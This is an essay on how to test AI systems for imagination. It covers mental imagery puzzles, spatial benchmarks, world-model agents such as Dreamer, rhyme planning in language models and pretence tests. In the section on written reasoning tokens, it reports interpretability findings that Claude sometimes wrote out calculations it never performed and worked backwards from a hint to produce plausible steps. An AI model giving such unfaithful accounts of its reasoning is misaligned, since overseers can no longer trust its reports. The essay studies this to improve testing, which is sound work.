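The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued for years about the format of mental imagery. Kosslyn thought imagery is pictorial, and Kosslyn, Pinker and colleagues (1979) set out a theory of how people generate, inspect and transform such images. Pylyshyn thought imagery consists of descriptions, in the same propositional format as other thoughts, even if it feels like looking at a picture.

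Much of the early evidence concerned timing. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler asked people whether two drawings showed the same object from different angles. The time people took to answer increased in direct proportion to the difference in angle, as if they were turning the object in their heads at a steady speed. Pylyshyn replied to findings like this that people know how real objects behave. If they think the task is to pretend to watch an object turn, they will take as long as a real object would, whatever format their thoughts have.

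Brain scans later gave Kosslyn's side better evidence. The primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, is laid out like a map, with neighbouring patches handling neighbouring parts of the view. When a person visualises a triangle, the active neurons form a roughly triangular pattern, as they do when the person sees one. Nanay, in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, counts this as pictorial, at least if a pictorial format is one that represents magnitudes with magnitudes, as a thermometer represents temperature with the height of its mercury. Kosslyn and others have since declared the debate over.

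It may not be. The same entry cites a survey in which researchers with less vivid imagery tended to favour Pylyshyn's view and those with more vivid imagery tended to favour Kosslyn's, so each side may partly have been describing its own experience. Experiments on reinterpreting images have also had mixed results. A later study with newly devised figures found that people did badly when they had to rotate an imagined figure and see it as something else.

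A language model takes in and produces text, so if the umbrella task requires a mental picture, a model should be bad at it.

### Sixty letter puzzles

McCarty and Morales gave the task to 100 people and a range of models. They took 12 of the 60 puzzles from Finke and colleagues and made the wording clearer. The new puzzles had two to four steps, and some had two letters in one step. The hardest of these combined an "S", a "C", a horizontal line and a "D" into a computer mouse.

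Each person did 15 randomly chosen puzzles. The instructions were audio recordings ("Imagine a B, as in Bravo") so that the look of printed letters wouldn't influence what people imagined. Participants could replay the recordings as often as they liked but were not allowed to draw.

Because several answers can be reasonable, another 376 people graded them. A grader saw a drawing of the finished figure and rated how well it represented a given label, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). Each answer usually got five ratings. These graders kept giving high marks to answers that merely repeated the instructions, such as "bd" for a "b" pushed against a "d", even when told to mark them down, so McCarty and Morales also graded every answer themselves. The final score is the average of the outside graders' mean and McCarty and Morales's own.

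| Solver | Mean score | p-value against people |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 | below .0001 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 3.35 | .0004 |
| o3-Pro | 3.31 | below .0001 |
| o3 | 3.13 | .0067 |
| People | 2.85 | |
| o3 with generated images | 2.77 | .673 |
| o4-mini | 2.66 | .441 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.65 | .590 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 2.04 | not reported |

A score of 3 means the label fits the figure "moderately", so nobody found the puzzles easy. GPT-5's score rose with each increase in the reasoning setting, with 2.53 at low and 2.97 at medium.

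Seeing earlier puzzles did not help o3. It averaged 3.18 when it did all 60 puzzles in one session and 3.11 when it started a fresh session for each, a difference that chance could easily produce. But o3 got no feedback during the long session, so this does not rule out that it could learn from corrections.

### Weak points in the comparison

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the model and people were equally good. With many comparisons, some p-values will be small by chance. McCarty and Morales corrected for this by dividing the usual threshold of .05 by 18, which gives .0028. The p-value for o3 is .0067, which is above that threshold, although they list o3 among the models that beat people. The p-values for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and o3-Pro are well below it.

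The p-values may also be too small. The statistical tests appear to treat every answer as independent, but each person gave 15 answers, and runs of the same model repeated the same 60 puzzles. Answers from one source tend to be similar, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The authors' own ratings are a bigger worry because they make up half of every score. The authors knew which object each puzzle was meant to produce, and they gave the top mark noticeably more often than the outside graders did. That would favour whichever solver gave the expected label most often. Both sets of ratings are public, so other researchers can check whether the models still lead on the outside graders' ratings alone.

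People also replied "I don't know" or something similar 54 times, while the models never did. This can't explain much of the gap, because even if all 54 replies had received the lowest score, leaving them out would raise the human average by only about 0.07.

The reasoning models beat people, but they could write down where each part of the figure was and consult their notes, whereas people had to hold the figure in their heads. People would probably have done better if they had been allowed to draw, since the students in the 1989 experiments often recognised a figure in their own drawing after missing it in their mental image.

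McCarty and Morales also dropped the guesses after each step. They tried to write puzzles whose answer was not apparent until the end, but a model may find hints in the wording that a person would not. For example, it might have learned that puzzles of this type with several letter "o"s often end in balloons or glasses. A simple control would give models the same letters with the positions left out or scrambled. If models still answered "ice cream" as often, their answers would not depend on how the letters were arranged.

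Even so, the best models probably worked out how the parts were arranged rather than guessing. The new puzzles combine rotations, reflections and attachments in ways that nobody had published, and Gemini 3 Pro's lead is large. The study is therefore good evidence of constructive imagining, but it is much less clear whether it is evidence of imagery.

### What the puzzles measure in people

Participants also completed the Vividness of Visual Imagery Questionnaire, which asks people to picture scenes and rate how clear the images are. Totals run from 16, for no imagery at all, to 80. Participants with more vivid imagery did not do better on the puzzles, as they should have if people solve them by looking at mental images. The correlation was slightly negative, at −0.17, and too weak to distinguish from zero.

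One participant scored 16 on the questionnaire, which indicates aphantasia, but ranked fifth of the 100 on the test. Three others with very weak imagery ranked 15th, 53rd and 56th. Of the seven people with the most vivid imagery, three ranked between 18th and 24th and four between 77th and 94th.

Individual ranks in this study are not very reliable. Each person did only 15 puzzles of very different difficulty, so a person's average could easily be 0.4 points too high or too low by chance. The same noise would also hide a modest link between vividness and performance. One person's fifth place is an anecdote, but it agrees with the wider research on aphantasia. In one experiment, for example, people with the condition were slower but more accurate at mental rotation.

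One explanation is that people with aphantasia solve the puzzles without imagery, perhaps by reasoning in words, as many of them report. In that case, a correct answer doesn't show that a person has imagery, or that a model does. The other explanation is that they have imagery but are not conscious of it. Nanay argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that this should be no surprise, because people with damage to the visual cortex can respond to things they are not aware of seeing, and if perception can be unconscious, so can imagery. If so, the puzzles may measure imagery, while the questionnaire measures only awareness of it.

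The puzzles cannot show which of these explanations is right, because both predict the same answers. Giving a model the vividness questionnaire would not help much either, because the model's replies would be self-reports, which have their own problems.

### Three explanations of the models' success

McCarty and Morales consider three ways a model might solve the puzzles. It might rely entirely on propositional reasoning, using what people have written about the shapes of letters and objects. It might still reason propositionally but draw on information it learned from pictures during training and stores in a language-like form. Or it might build and transform something like a picture.

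They think a picture is the least likely, because it would require the model to compose images step by step, which image generators do badly. When they had o3 draw each step with OpenAI's image tool and then use the drawings, its average fell from 3.13 to 2.77. This is weak evidence about what happens inside o3 when it isn't drawing, because the image tool is a separate system, and its mistakes could lower o3's average even if o3's own imagery were good.

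The benefit of extra reasoning fits the propositional explanations better, because the gain came from writing more text. More time might also help a solver that inspects a picture.

It is harder to tell whether training on pictures helps. All the models that beat people also accept images, so we can't tell from their scores what training on text alone can achieve. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between two open-weight models. Qwen 3, which handles only text, scored 1.58, and Qwen 3 VL, which also accepts images, scored 1.99. The difference was not statistically significant, and both models scored so far below people that we can learn little from them about how the best models succeed. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that training on pictures helps, since it found that models with vision fail to use their visual representations on text tasks, although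 further training can help them do so.

Another proposal divides imagery into two abilities. Object imagery represents how things look, including their colour, texture and fine detail. Spatial imagery represents where things are and how they move. Some patients with brain damage lose conscious imagery but can still reason about space. In a study where people drew rooms from memory, those with aphantasia left out objects but put the ones they remembered in the right places.

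The letter puzzles depend almost entirely on spatial relations. None requires imagining the umbrella's colour or the ice cream's texture. Someone with good spatial imagery and no object imagery could do very well. This would explain how people with aphantasia score without assuming that they think only in words. A model might likewise solve the puzzles by accurately tracking where each stroke is, without anything like object imagery.

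McCarty and Morales describe their result as "emergent" mental imagery that may be propositional, which stretches the term. Most psychologists define imagery as perception-like, and by that definition a model that works out the figure from a written list of parts has solved the task without using imagery.

### Nanay's definition applied to generative models

Nanay defines mental imagery as perceptual processing that is not triggered by matching sensory input. Nanay (2019) explains perceptual processing as the kind that also occurs in perception. A generative model easily meets the condition about triggers, because it responds to a typed request for an apple rather than to light from one. It is harder to establish whether the processing that follows is perceptual.

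Langland-Hassan thinks the process a network uses to generate something new could reasonably count as mental imagery. During training, a network learns to tell things apart, for example by sorting pictures of goats from other pictures. When it later produces something new, it reuses the same connections, but they are activated by a prompt rather than a picture. This resembles how a person visualises a goat using some of the brain areas they use to see one.

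Testing for mental imagery by checking whether a system reuses its perceptual connections works better for some systems than for others. In one design that Langland-Hassan describes, one network makes fake goat pictures while another tries to detect them. The first network never learned to recognise the pictures, so it doesn't reuse perceptual connections in any straightforward way. A language model trained only on text uses the same weights to read and to write, but it has only ever perceived text, so at most it could have something like the imagery of words.

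Models that take in both text and pictures are better candidates for mental imagery. But when someone types in a letter puzzle, the network that converts pictures into numbers isn't used. This differs from people, because the best evidence of human imagery comes from the early visual areas, which that network most resembles. The language network could still process the words "a triangle pointing up" in much the same way as it processes a picture of one. Testing this requires examining the model's activations, because its answers to puzzles can't show whether it does.

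Models that generate pictures while they reason seem to be the clearest case, though the definition covers at most part of what they do. Producing the picture may count as imagery, but processing the finished picture as input is perception, because an actual picture triggers it. Such a model is more like a person who makes a sketch and looks at it than one who imagines the picture with their eyes shut.

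Langland-Hassan adds that a model's lack of a pictorial format matters only if human imagery has that format. If Pylyshyn was right that human imagery isn't pictorial, then lacking pictures doesn't by itself rule out imagery in a model.

Shepherd, in *The nature of mental imagery*, argues that the definition is too minimal to support all the claims Nanay bases on it. For example, Nanay uses imagery to replace object files, the records that the visual system keeps of each moving object, on the grounds that imagery is simpler. Shepherd replies that the definition doesn't guarantee that imagery is simple, since perception itself may use complicated and partly language-like representations. For the same reason, even if a model met the definition, we would not know what format its imagery has or whether it could rotate an imagined chair.

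Dan Cavedon-Taylor objects to treating imagery as a perceptual state, because disorders of imagery would then count as disorders of perception. Many people with aphantasia see perfectly well. Whether or not he is right, a good test has to separate imagery from perception, because a model can fail a visual puzzle either because it can't imagine the next step or because it misreads the picture.

### Puzzles that begin with a picture

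Most newer tests show the model a picture and ask what would happen if something in it moved. Models do much worse on these than on the letter puzzles. *Hyperphantasia* (Sepehri, Tinaz and colleagues, 2025) used four kinds of artificial puzzle and found that models did far worse than people, though some models could partly recognise the patterns. In *Spatial-IQ* (2026), accuracy on mental rotation by 90 degrees ranged from 3.5 percent for a GLM model to 40.1 percent for a Claude model.

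Hayashi and Hirata (2026), in *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models*, tried to find out what goes wrong. Each of their 40 problems shows a small stack of cubes and three alternatives, two of which are the same stack seen from another angle. The task is to pick the one that is not. Guessing would get 33 percent right, and people had scored about 79 percent in an earlier study. GPT-5.2 scored 50 percent, Gemini 3.5 Pro 40 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 37.5 percent.

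Hayashi and Hirata then gave GPT-5.2 a program that stored the objects in three dimensions, rotated them on command and returned pictures. If the model's only problem was holding and rotating an image internally, the program should have fixed it. GPT-5.2's accuracy ranged from 50 to 62.5 percent over ten runs. The newer GPT-5.4 did slightly worse, at 45 to 52 percent, but they had written the instructions with GPT-5.2 in mind.

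Two further experiments suggest that GPT-5.2 could not steer the program because it could not see which way things had turned. When it could reset the objects to a standard position, so that matching stacks looked identical, it scored between 85 and 97.5 percent. It could compare pictures well enough once they were lined up. But when Hayashi and Hirata showed it pictures of an object before and after a 15-degree turn, it named the right direction in only one case out of six.

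Hayashi and Hirata call this deficit "functional aphantasia", but stress that the term is only a metaphor. It is misleading, because people with aphantasia see movement normally and are good at mental rotation, which these models do badly. The experiment is better evidence of poor spatial perception than of missing imagery. Hayashi and Hirata also tested imagined rotation directly, which is more relevant. Four image-generating models had to draw an object as it would look after turning 30 degrees to the left, and all of them returned the original picture unchanged.

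In *MentisOculi*, Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026) built the most informative of these tests. They designed the puzzles to be easy to picture but awkward to put into words, and to require the solver to keep updating the picture. In one task, the solver must work out where the holes will be after a sheet of paper is folded, punched and unfolded. In another, called Rush Hour, the solver sees a crowded car park and must find the moves that let a red car out. The cars stand at odd angles, so a simple grid can't describe their positions. Each of the five tasks has five levels of difficulty, with 30 puzzles per level.

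No model did better than chance at the hardest level. Most could not reliably beat chance even at the easiest level, except on a task that involved fitting shapes into an outline. On Rush Hour, people still solved more than 60 percent of the hardest puzzles. The human group was only five doctoral students, two of whom co-wrote the study, but Zeller and colleagues wanted to measure how well people can do rather than how well the average person does. Gemini 3 performed about as well as these people would have with a time limit of 5 to 10 seconds.

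The team then rewrote the Rush Hour puzzles as text, giving the coordinates, size and direction of every car. People find this version very tedious. Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 solved the text puzzles about as well as people solve the picture versions.

This helps to explain why models can beat people at one imagery task and fail badly at others. The letter puzzles are given as text that names the parts and states their positions, so a model can start reasoning at once. Rush Hour is given as a picture, so the model has to extract the positions first. Both results fit the idea that models are good at reasoning about a layout that someone has described to them. A person who relied on mental pictures would probably show the opposite pattern.

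### Models built to think in images

In tests by Zeller and colleagues, models that can produce pictures as part of their reasoning usually did worse than closely related models that reasoned only in text, even though pictures should help most with visual puzzles. One cause was mistakes in the pictures, which accumulated from step to step. To see whether this was the only cause, the team replaced the pictures with correct ones.

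Correct pictures helped a lot on the task of fitting shapes into an outline. On the paper-folding task and a similar one with hinged shapes, they only brought the models back up to the level of related text-only models. On the remaining tasks, the models could not reliably beat chance even with correct pictures. Imagery is useful to people because they can read an answer off it, which these models often failed to do.

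The pictures and the text also seem to follow separate plans. Zeller and colleagues worked out the moves shown in a model's Rush Hour pictures and compared them with the moves in its written answer. Even at the easiest level, about half of the puzzles the model solved were solved only in the pictures or only in the text. If the model were using its pictures to decide what to write, both should have been right or both wrong much more often.

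*Machine Mental Imagery* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced Mirage, a model that mixes ordinary reasoning tokens with "latent visual tokens", which are lists of numbers that training has tied to images. The model uses these tokens without turning them into a visible picture. This is the closest of all the designs to the everyday idea of a private mental image.

Zeller and colleagues trained a model in this way on Rush Hour, with 200 examples for each level. It beat the text-only models at the second and third levels, but fell almost to chance at the fifth. Similar training with text alone gave most of the benefit, so much of the improvement probably came from practicing the puzzle.

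*Mental Imagery That Matters* (2026) tested more directly whether Mirage relies on its visual tokens. The researchers disturbed either these tokens or the written reasoning, and measured how much the probability of the original answer fell. It fell more when they disturbed the text. They call this failure "mental simulation collapse", meaning that the model appears to reason visually but its answer depends almost entirely on the text. The visual tokens may still have some effect, and the paper also proposes a way to make models depend on them more. But the result shows why an internal state that designers call an image should not count as imagery until someone has checked that the model uses it.

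*MentalThink* (2026) has a model think in SVG, a format that describes drawings in code, for example by giving a circle's size and position. The researchers call this explicit mental imagery and report that it improves the model's reasoning. The code specifies every detail of a picture, but it is text made of separate symbols, which is the sort of thing Pylyshyn thought human imagery might be. A related benchmark, *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026), asked text-only models to plan pictures in words. Another system then turned the plans into images, and the structure of some was still recognisable. The researchers take this as evidence of good visual planning, but explicitly not of private mental imagery.

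The newest general-purpose models in these results are GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Pro, both from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and their successors may already do much better. Scores on the letter puzzles rose from 2.12 for GPT-4.1 (April 2025) to 3.65 for Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025). If a later model solves Rush Hour from the picture, testers will still need to know whether it moves the cars in something like a mental image. It might instead have become better at reading the cars' coordinates from the picture, and then do the same calculations that Gemini 3 could already do from text.

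## Testing for the simulation of possibilities

To solve Rush Hour, you have to work out where each move would leave the other cars, whether you picture the car park or calculate with coordinates. AI researchers often use "imagination" to mean this kind of looking ahead. A system with imagination in this sense has a world model, which predicts what will happen after a given action, and runs it forward to compare actions without taking them. This form of constructive imagining is well suited to testing because a wrong prediction can reveal how the system made it.

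### How a system tries out actions in advance

Suppose a robot has to roll a ball into a marked zone on a table without rolling it off the far edge, a task adapted from *A talk on world models*. The table is 95 cm long, the zone runs from 70 to 85 cm, and the ball is at rest at 40 cm. The robot can tap the ball gently, which starts it rolling at 20 cm per second, or push it hard, which starts it at 40 cm per second. The robot has learned from earlier attempts that the ball's speed halves at the end of each second and stays constant in between.

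The state is the ball's position and speed. The world model predicts the next state for each action, then uses that prediction to predict the state after it. The robot gets a reward of 1 for every second that ends with the ball in the zone, and −10 if the ball falls.

| Time | Gentle tap | Reward | Hard push | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 60 cm | 0 | 80 cm | 1 |
| 2 seconds | 70 cm | 1 | 100 cm, off the table | −10 |
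| 3 seconds | 75 cm | 1 | | |

To score a path, the robot adds up its rewards and gives later ones slightly less weight:

score = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃

With γ = 0.9, the gentle tap scores 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 and the hard push scores 1 − 9 = −8, so the robot taps gently. If it had looked only one second ahead, it would have pushed hard.

The robot then checks where the ball actually is and plans again, because each prediction depends on the one before and small errors grow. *A talk on world models* compares this to replaying a chess game in your head, where the position is clear for a few moves and mostly guesswork after twenty.

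Suppose someone has covered the table with felt, so the ball actually keeps only a quarter of its speed each second. The gentle tap leaves it at about 67 cm, just short of the zone. The robot has failed, but it made the right choice given its prediction. A robot that repeated whatever had worked before might also have tapped gently, but it would not have predicted a ball at 75 cm.

### From imagination machines to Dreamer

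*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the idea to a 1990 design by Jürgen Schmidhuber and credits a 2018 paper by David Ha and Schmidhuber with first making it work at scale from raw images.

In *Imagination Machines*, the computer scientist Sridhar Mahadevan (2018) called for a much broader programme, arguing that AI had become good at finding patterns in data and should now learn to reason about causes, use analogies and invent problems of its own. One early example was ALVINN, a self-driving vehicle from 1989, which used a simple model of driving to generate many hypothetical situations from each real one. A later essay, Mahadevan's *Machines who Imagine*, contrasted describing the world as it is with answering "what if" and "why" questions. Mahadevan thought that game-playing systems at the time were completely incapable of creating a new Atari game, but language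 models can now write simple video games on request.

The best-known systems that learn from imagined experience are the Dreamer programs, which play video games and control robots. According to *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Dreamer turns each observation into a compact list of numbers. It uses that list and an action to predict the next list, the reward, and whether the episode will continue. It can therefore predict successive steps without generating an image of each one.

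DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft from scratch without human data, according to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). It learned partly by playing the real game. The latest version, Dreamer 4, learned only from recordings of other people playing. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, describe three stages:

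1. The world model learns to predict what happens next from 2,541 hours of recorded play.
2. The program learns to imitate the players and to predict rewards.
3. Starting from recorded moments, the program generates its own sequences of predicted play, scores them, and becomes more likely to choose the actions that scored well.

Hafner and colleagues then ran the program in the real game for 1,000 one-hour episodes. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90 percent of them and an iron pickaxe in 29 percent, and found diamonds in 0.7 percent. The diamond rate is low, but experienced players need about 20 minutes and some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions to find one. The better evidence is that the program became more successful and faster after the third stage, when it practiced on predicted play, so the predictions had contributed something that imitation had not.

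Dreamer tries out possible moves, as Stuart says, but unlike the ball-rolling robot, it does so only during training. When it plays, it acts without looking ahead, like a footballer who has rehearsed a penalty in her head many times and then just takes it. A tester who studied only its play would miss the imagined practice.

Hafner and colleagues also checked the world model by having a person play inside it, so that every image on the screen was a prediction. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall and riding a boat, compared with five in the best rival model. After the player placed a few blocks, the rival model tended to fill in a large structure that the player had never built. We would expect this from a system that continues a familiar pattern instead of predicting the effect of each action. But Dreamer 4 can use only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and items in the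 player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

A further experiment tested whether the model had learned what actions do in general. The training data included video from all three regions of the game, but recorded the players' actions in only one. On one measure of image accuracy, the model's gain in the other two regions was 76 percent of what it would have been with all the actions recorded. The model could not have memorised the effects of actions in those regions, because its training data did not include the actions players took there.

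### Whether this counts as imagining

In *Imagination-Based Artificial Intelligence*, Gan (2025) discusses a simpler system that identifies chairs. A robot photographs an object from several sides and builds a three-dimensional model of it. A physics program drops the model from different angles to find the positions in which it is stable, then drops a simulated person onto it. If the person ends up sitting in at least one trial, the system classifies the object as a chair.

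After training on only 30 examples, this system was 97 percent accurate on 300 test images. Neural networks that classified images by appearance stayed below 90 percent, although one had trained on nearly 10,000 examples. The comparison slightly favours the simulation because its engineers had already built in information about what a chair is for, which can't help it recognise a face.

The engineers say that their system "imagines" someone sitting down. Gan gives three reasons to take the word seriously. First, the simulation represents a real object in a situation that isn't actual, as human imagining often does. Second, the system uses it much as people use imagining, to predict what would happen if someone sat there. Third, the two are reliable under similar conditions. In Kind's account of how imagining can justify a belief, the imagined situation has to match the real one in the relevant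 respects and then develop realistically, and so does a simulated one.

However, Gan points out that human imagining seems to involve understanding and perhaps consciousness, and that people also use it to enjoy fiction and see things from someone else's point of view. Nobody would think the chair detector is conscious because it runs a physics program. Gan concludes that either "imagination" is a metaphor here, or we need to reconsider what AI systems can do.

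Whether these systems have imagination can depend on the sense of the word. Both fit the description of constructive imagining, but that description is broad enough to include a weather forecast. Dreamer 4 has a stronger claim to something like mental imagery than the other system or a weather forecast, because it represents the frames it predicts in the same way as the frames it receives. This comes close to Nanay's requirement of perceptual representation without matching input. Neither system gives much evidence of attitude imagining. Dreamer's imagined actions do not press any keys in the real game, but only because its engineers kept those actions separate from the game.

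### A rhyme chosen in advance

Language models have no separate world model, and they learn to predict text rather than the results of actions, but they might still look ahead within their activations. The best-known evidence concerns rhyme. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from October 2024. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

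To test when the model chooses a rhyme, the researchers looked for features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to write word by word and find a rhyme only at the end.

When the researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. These interventions worked only when made at the line break. In a sample of 25 other poems, adding a feature for a new word made the model end its line with that word 70 percent of the time. The planned word also influenced the words before it. For example, the "rabbit" feature made the model more likely to write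 "like", which sets up a comparison with an animal.

This is strong evidence that the model sometimes chose an ending and wrote towards it, because changing the choice changed the whole line. It may not have done so every time, since Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method also gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

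Attempts to find the same thing in other models have had mixed results. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts a model as planning only if its representation of a future word causes it both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that lead up to it. The largest model tested, with 14 billion weights, met both conditions on a simple task. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", it used a feature for "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". With couplets, the researchers could often change the rhyme, but the new lines didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better than the old ones had.

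Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion. In 23 models, they found that changing activations at the end of the first line altered both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. But the effect of a change at the last word of that line is hard to interpret, because that word sets the rhyme. A model could use the altered activations at that word when it generates the rhyme, without having planned ahead.

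The line break is a better place to look. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found information about the coming rhyme there in the largest models of three families. They then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the other rhyme in up to 63 percent of lines. It had almost no effect in the other models, including one with 70 billion weights, so those models contained the information but did not use it. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried a similar replacement in much smaller models and saw the other rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin takes this to limit where the original finding applies, not to refute it.

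Choosing a rhyme, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did, is not the same as simulating possibilities. The robot predicted where each action would lead and compared the results. Claude had two possible endings for its line and wrote towards one, but the study did not show that it had worked out a line for each ending and picked the better one.

### Changing the rules

If a model can simulate possibilities, it should be able to work out what follows from rules it has never seen. Mahadevan called reasoning about such counterfactuals a hallmark of imagination. One way to test for this is to change a rule in a familiar task so that the usual answer becomes wrong.

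For example, 27 + 35 is 62 in ordinary arithmetic but 63 in base 9, where each column carries at nine instead of ten. A model that answers 62 when asked to work in base 9 has probably used the ordinary rule.

Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues built eleven tasks of this kind in 2023, including addition in base 9 and chess with the knights and bishops swapped. GPT-4 and other models of the time usually did better than chance, but worse than they did under the normal rules. They had some ability to apply unfamiliar rules, but also relied on what they had seen most often. The scores are a poor guide to current models.

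A perfect score from a newer model would not by itself show imagination, because textbooks explain base 9 and the model may have practised it in training. A pocket calculator set to base 9 also gets 63 without imagining a different arithmetic. Better tests use invented rules that appear in no textbook and require the model to work out their consequences several steps later. They should also check separately that the model has understood the rule, since a wrong answer may come from misreading the instructions rather than from a failure to simulate.

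A model can also combine recall and calculation to reach an answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the size of the sum, while another supplied the stored fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add to one ending in 5. The same stored fact helped the model predict the finishing time in a table of astronomical observations. A memorised fact can therefore be part of a flexible procedure, so a tester has to ask whether the model recalled the whole answer or only some of the steps.

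### Alternatives written out in reasoning tokens

Many current models seem to simulate possibilities in the text they write. Asked about the ball, a model might write that a hard push would send it off the table, that a gentle tap would leave it in the zone, and that it should therefore tap gently. This looks just like the robot's procedure, and it may be the same procedure carried out in words.

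But the text may not determine the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives several examples. In one, Claude was asked how it had added 36 and 59 and described carrying the 1, the method taught in school, but it had used two sets of features instead. Claude gave that explanation after answering, so it is only indirect evidence about reasoning written beforehand.

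The other examples are more direct. When Claude was asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote as if it had calculated the answer, but the researchers found no trace of a calculation in its activations. When they included a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to produce steps that would lead there. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, its activations did contain the intermediate step it wrote down. So written reasoning is only sometimes accurate, and the text alone doesn't show when.

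Working backwards from a hint particularly weakens the claim that a model is simulating, because the outcome then determines the predicted steps. Hafner and colleagues designed Dreamer 4 to prevent something similar. The part that predicts the future receives the actions but not the current task, so the task can't directly bias its predictions. In a language model, the same network predicts the results, compares them and writes the conclusion, and nothing in the design separates these processes.

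A tester can check whether a model's written reasoning affects its choice by editing that reasoning. Suppose the model has written that a gentle tap would leave the ball at 75 cm. The tester changes this to 50 cm, well short of the zone, and lets the model continue. If it now rejects the gentle tap, its choice depended on the written prediction. If it still recommends the tap without correcting the number, the prediction probably didn't affect the choice. If it notices the change and recalculates, it has shown that it can work out the position again, but the tester still doesn't know whether the original sentence affected its choice. This test requires access to the full reasoning, which companies often hide from users.

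### Telling simulation from recall

The most useful evidence comes from a model's mistakes. If the model reaches its answer by predicting a series of states, an error in one state should carry through to the answer. If it recalls the answer, its errors should resemble familiar answers.

For example, a tester describes a world where a rolling ball doubles its speed every second. The ball starts at 5 cm per second, and the model has to give its position after three seconds without writing any reasoning. The correct positions after one, two and three seconds are 5, 15 and 35 cm. The tester also makes copies of the session and asks them for the position after two seconds. In this example, the copies consistently give the wrong answer, 20 cm.

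| Answer for three seconds | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 40 cm | The model continued from its own wrong state: 20 cm, plus 20 cm in the third second |
| About 9 cm | It used the familiar pattern of a ball that slows down |
| 35 cm | It reached the right answer by a route that did not pass through the wrong state, such as a formula |

Here a correct answer counts against step-by-step simulation, which an ordinary score would not show. The result on a single item could be a coincidence, so the tester needs many items, with different wrong states that predict different wrong answers. Strong models will rarely make mistakes on three steps of easy arithmetic, so the problems have to be long or strange enough to produce errors.

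Researchers can also cause an error by altering a model's internal features. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found that features for Texas were active before it answered "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so the answer depended on the intermediate step. This is evidence of reasoning in stages but not of simulation, because nothing in the question unfolds over time. The same method would test for simulation if the question were about a moving ball and the altered feature represented the ball's position after two seconds.

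Accuracy should also fall as the number of steps grows, because errors build up in a simulation as they do in the robot's predictions. This is weaker evidence, since long problems are harder for many reasons. The amount of reasoning a model writes is weaker evidence still, because Pylyshyn's objection about rotation times applies to it. A model may write more about longer problems only because people do, though that habit would not lead it to answer 40 cm.

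## Testing for pretence

A model may correctly work out where a ball would be in a world where rolling balls speed up, but this doesn't show whether it still treats real balls as slowing down. Pretending requires both working out what follows within the game and keeping the game separate from what is true. Psychologists have tested two-year-olds for this combination, the simplest form of attitude imagining, by playing pretend with them.

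### Leslie's tea party

*Pretending and believing* (Leslie, 1994) describes a pretend tea party with empty cups. Ten children aged 26 to 36 months joined a birthday party for a toy seal, and each pretended to fill two toy cups from a bottle. The experimenter turned one cup upside down, shook it and put it back, then asked the child to point to the full cup and the empty cup. All ten chose correctly. If they had all been guessing, the chance of that result would have been about one in a thousand.

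Nobody told the children that the tipped cup was now empty. They inferred it from what they knew about real cups. They were pretending something true, because both cups were actually empty. A child could therefore say which cup was "full" only by following the game.

A child might still point to the right cup by using "empty" to mean whichever cup somebody has turned over. The party's other scenes make this unlikely, because the children had to supply the answers themselves. When a "full" cup was tipped over a toy pig's head, one child said the pig had got wet, another wiped it with a tissue, and another refilled the cup. After a toy lamb rolled in an imaginary puddle and had a bath, all nine children who were asked to dress it reached for the bare patch of table where its imaginary clothes lay. The only two children who failed said they didn't know or gave no answer.

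Leslie explains this by what he calls decoupling. Someone can think that a cup is empty and pretend that it is full without contradicting themselves, because the pretend thought is, in effect, inside quotation marks. The usual logic still applies inside the quotation marks, so pretending that one cup is both full and empty is a contradiction, just as believing it would be.

Leslie thinks children do this with a special mental representation, which records who is pretending, about which real object, and what they pretend about it. A rival theory, which Friedman and Leslie (2007) reject, treats children's understanding of pretence as an understanding of behaviour. Testers of language models can borrow the idea of decoupling without settling this dispute.

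### Pretend juice for a bonobo

*Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo* (Bastos and Krupenye, 2026) reports tests on an ape instead of children. Kanzi was 43, had grown up among people, and communicated with a board of more than 300 symbols. He could also answer spoken questions by pointing. In training with real juice, he pointed to the right container all 18 times.

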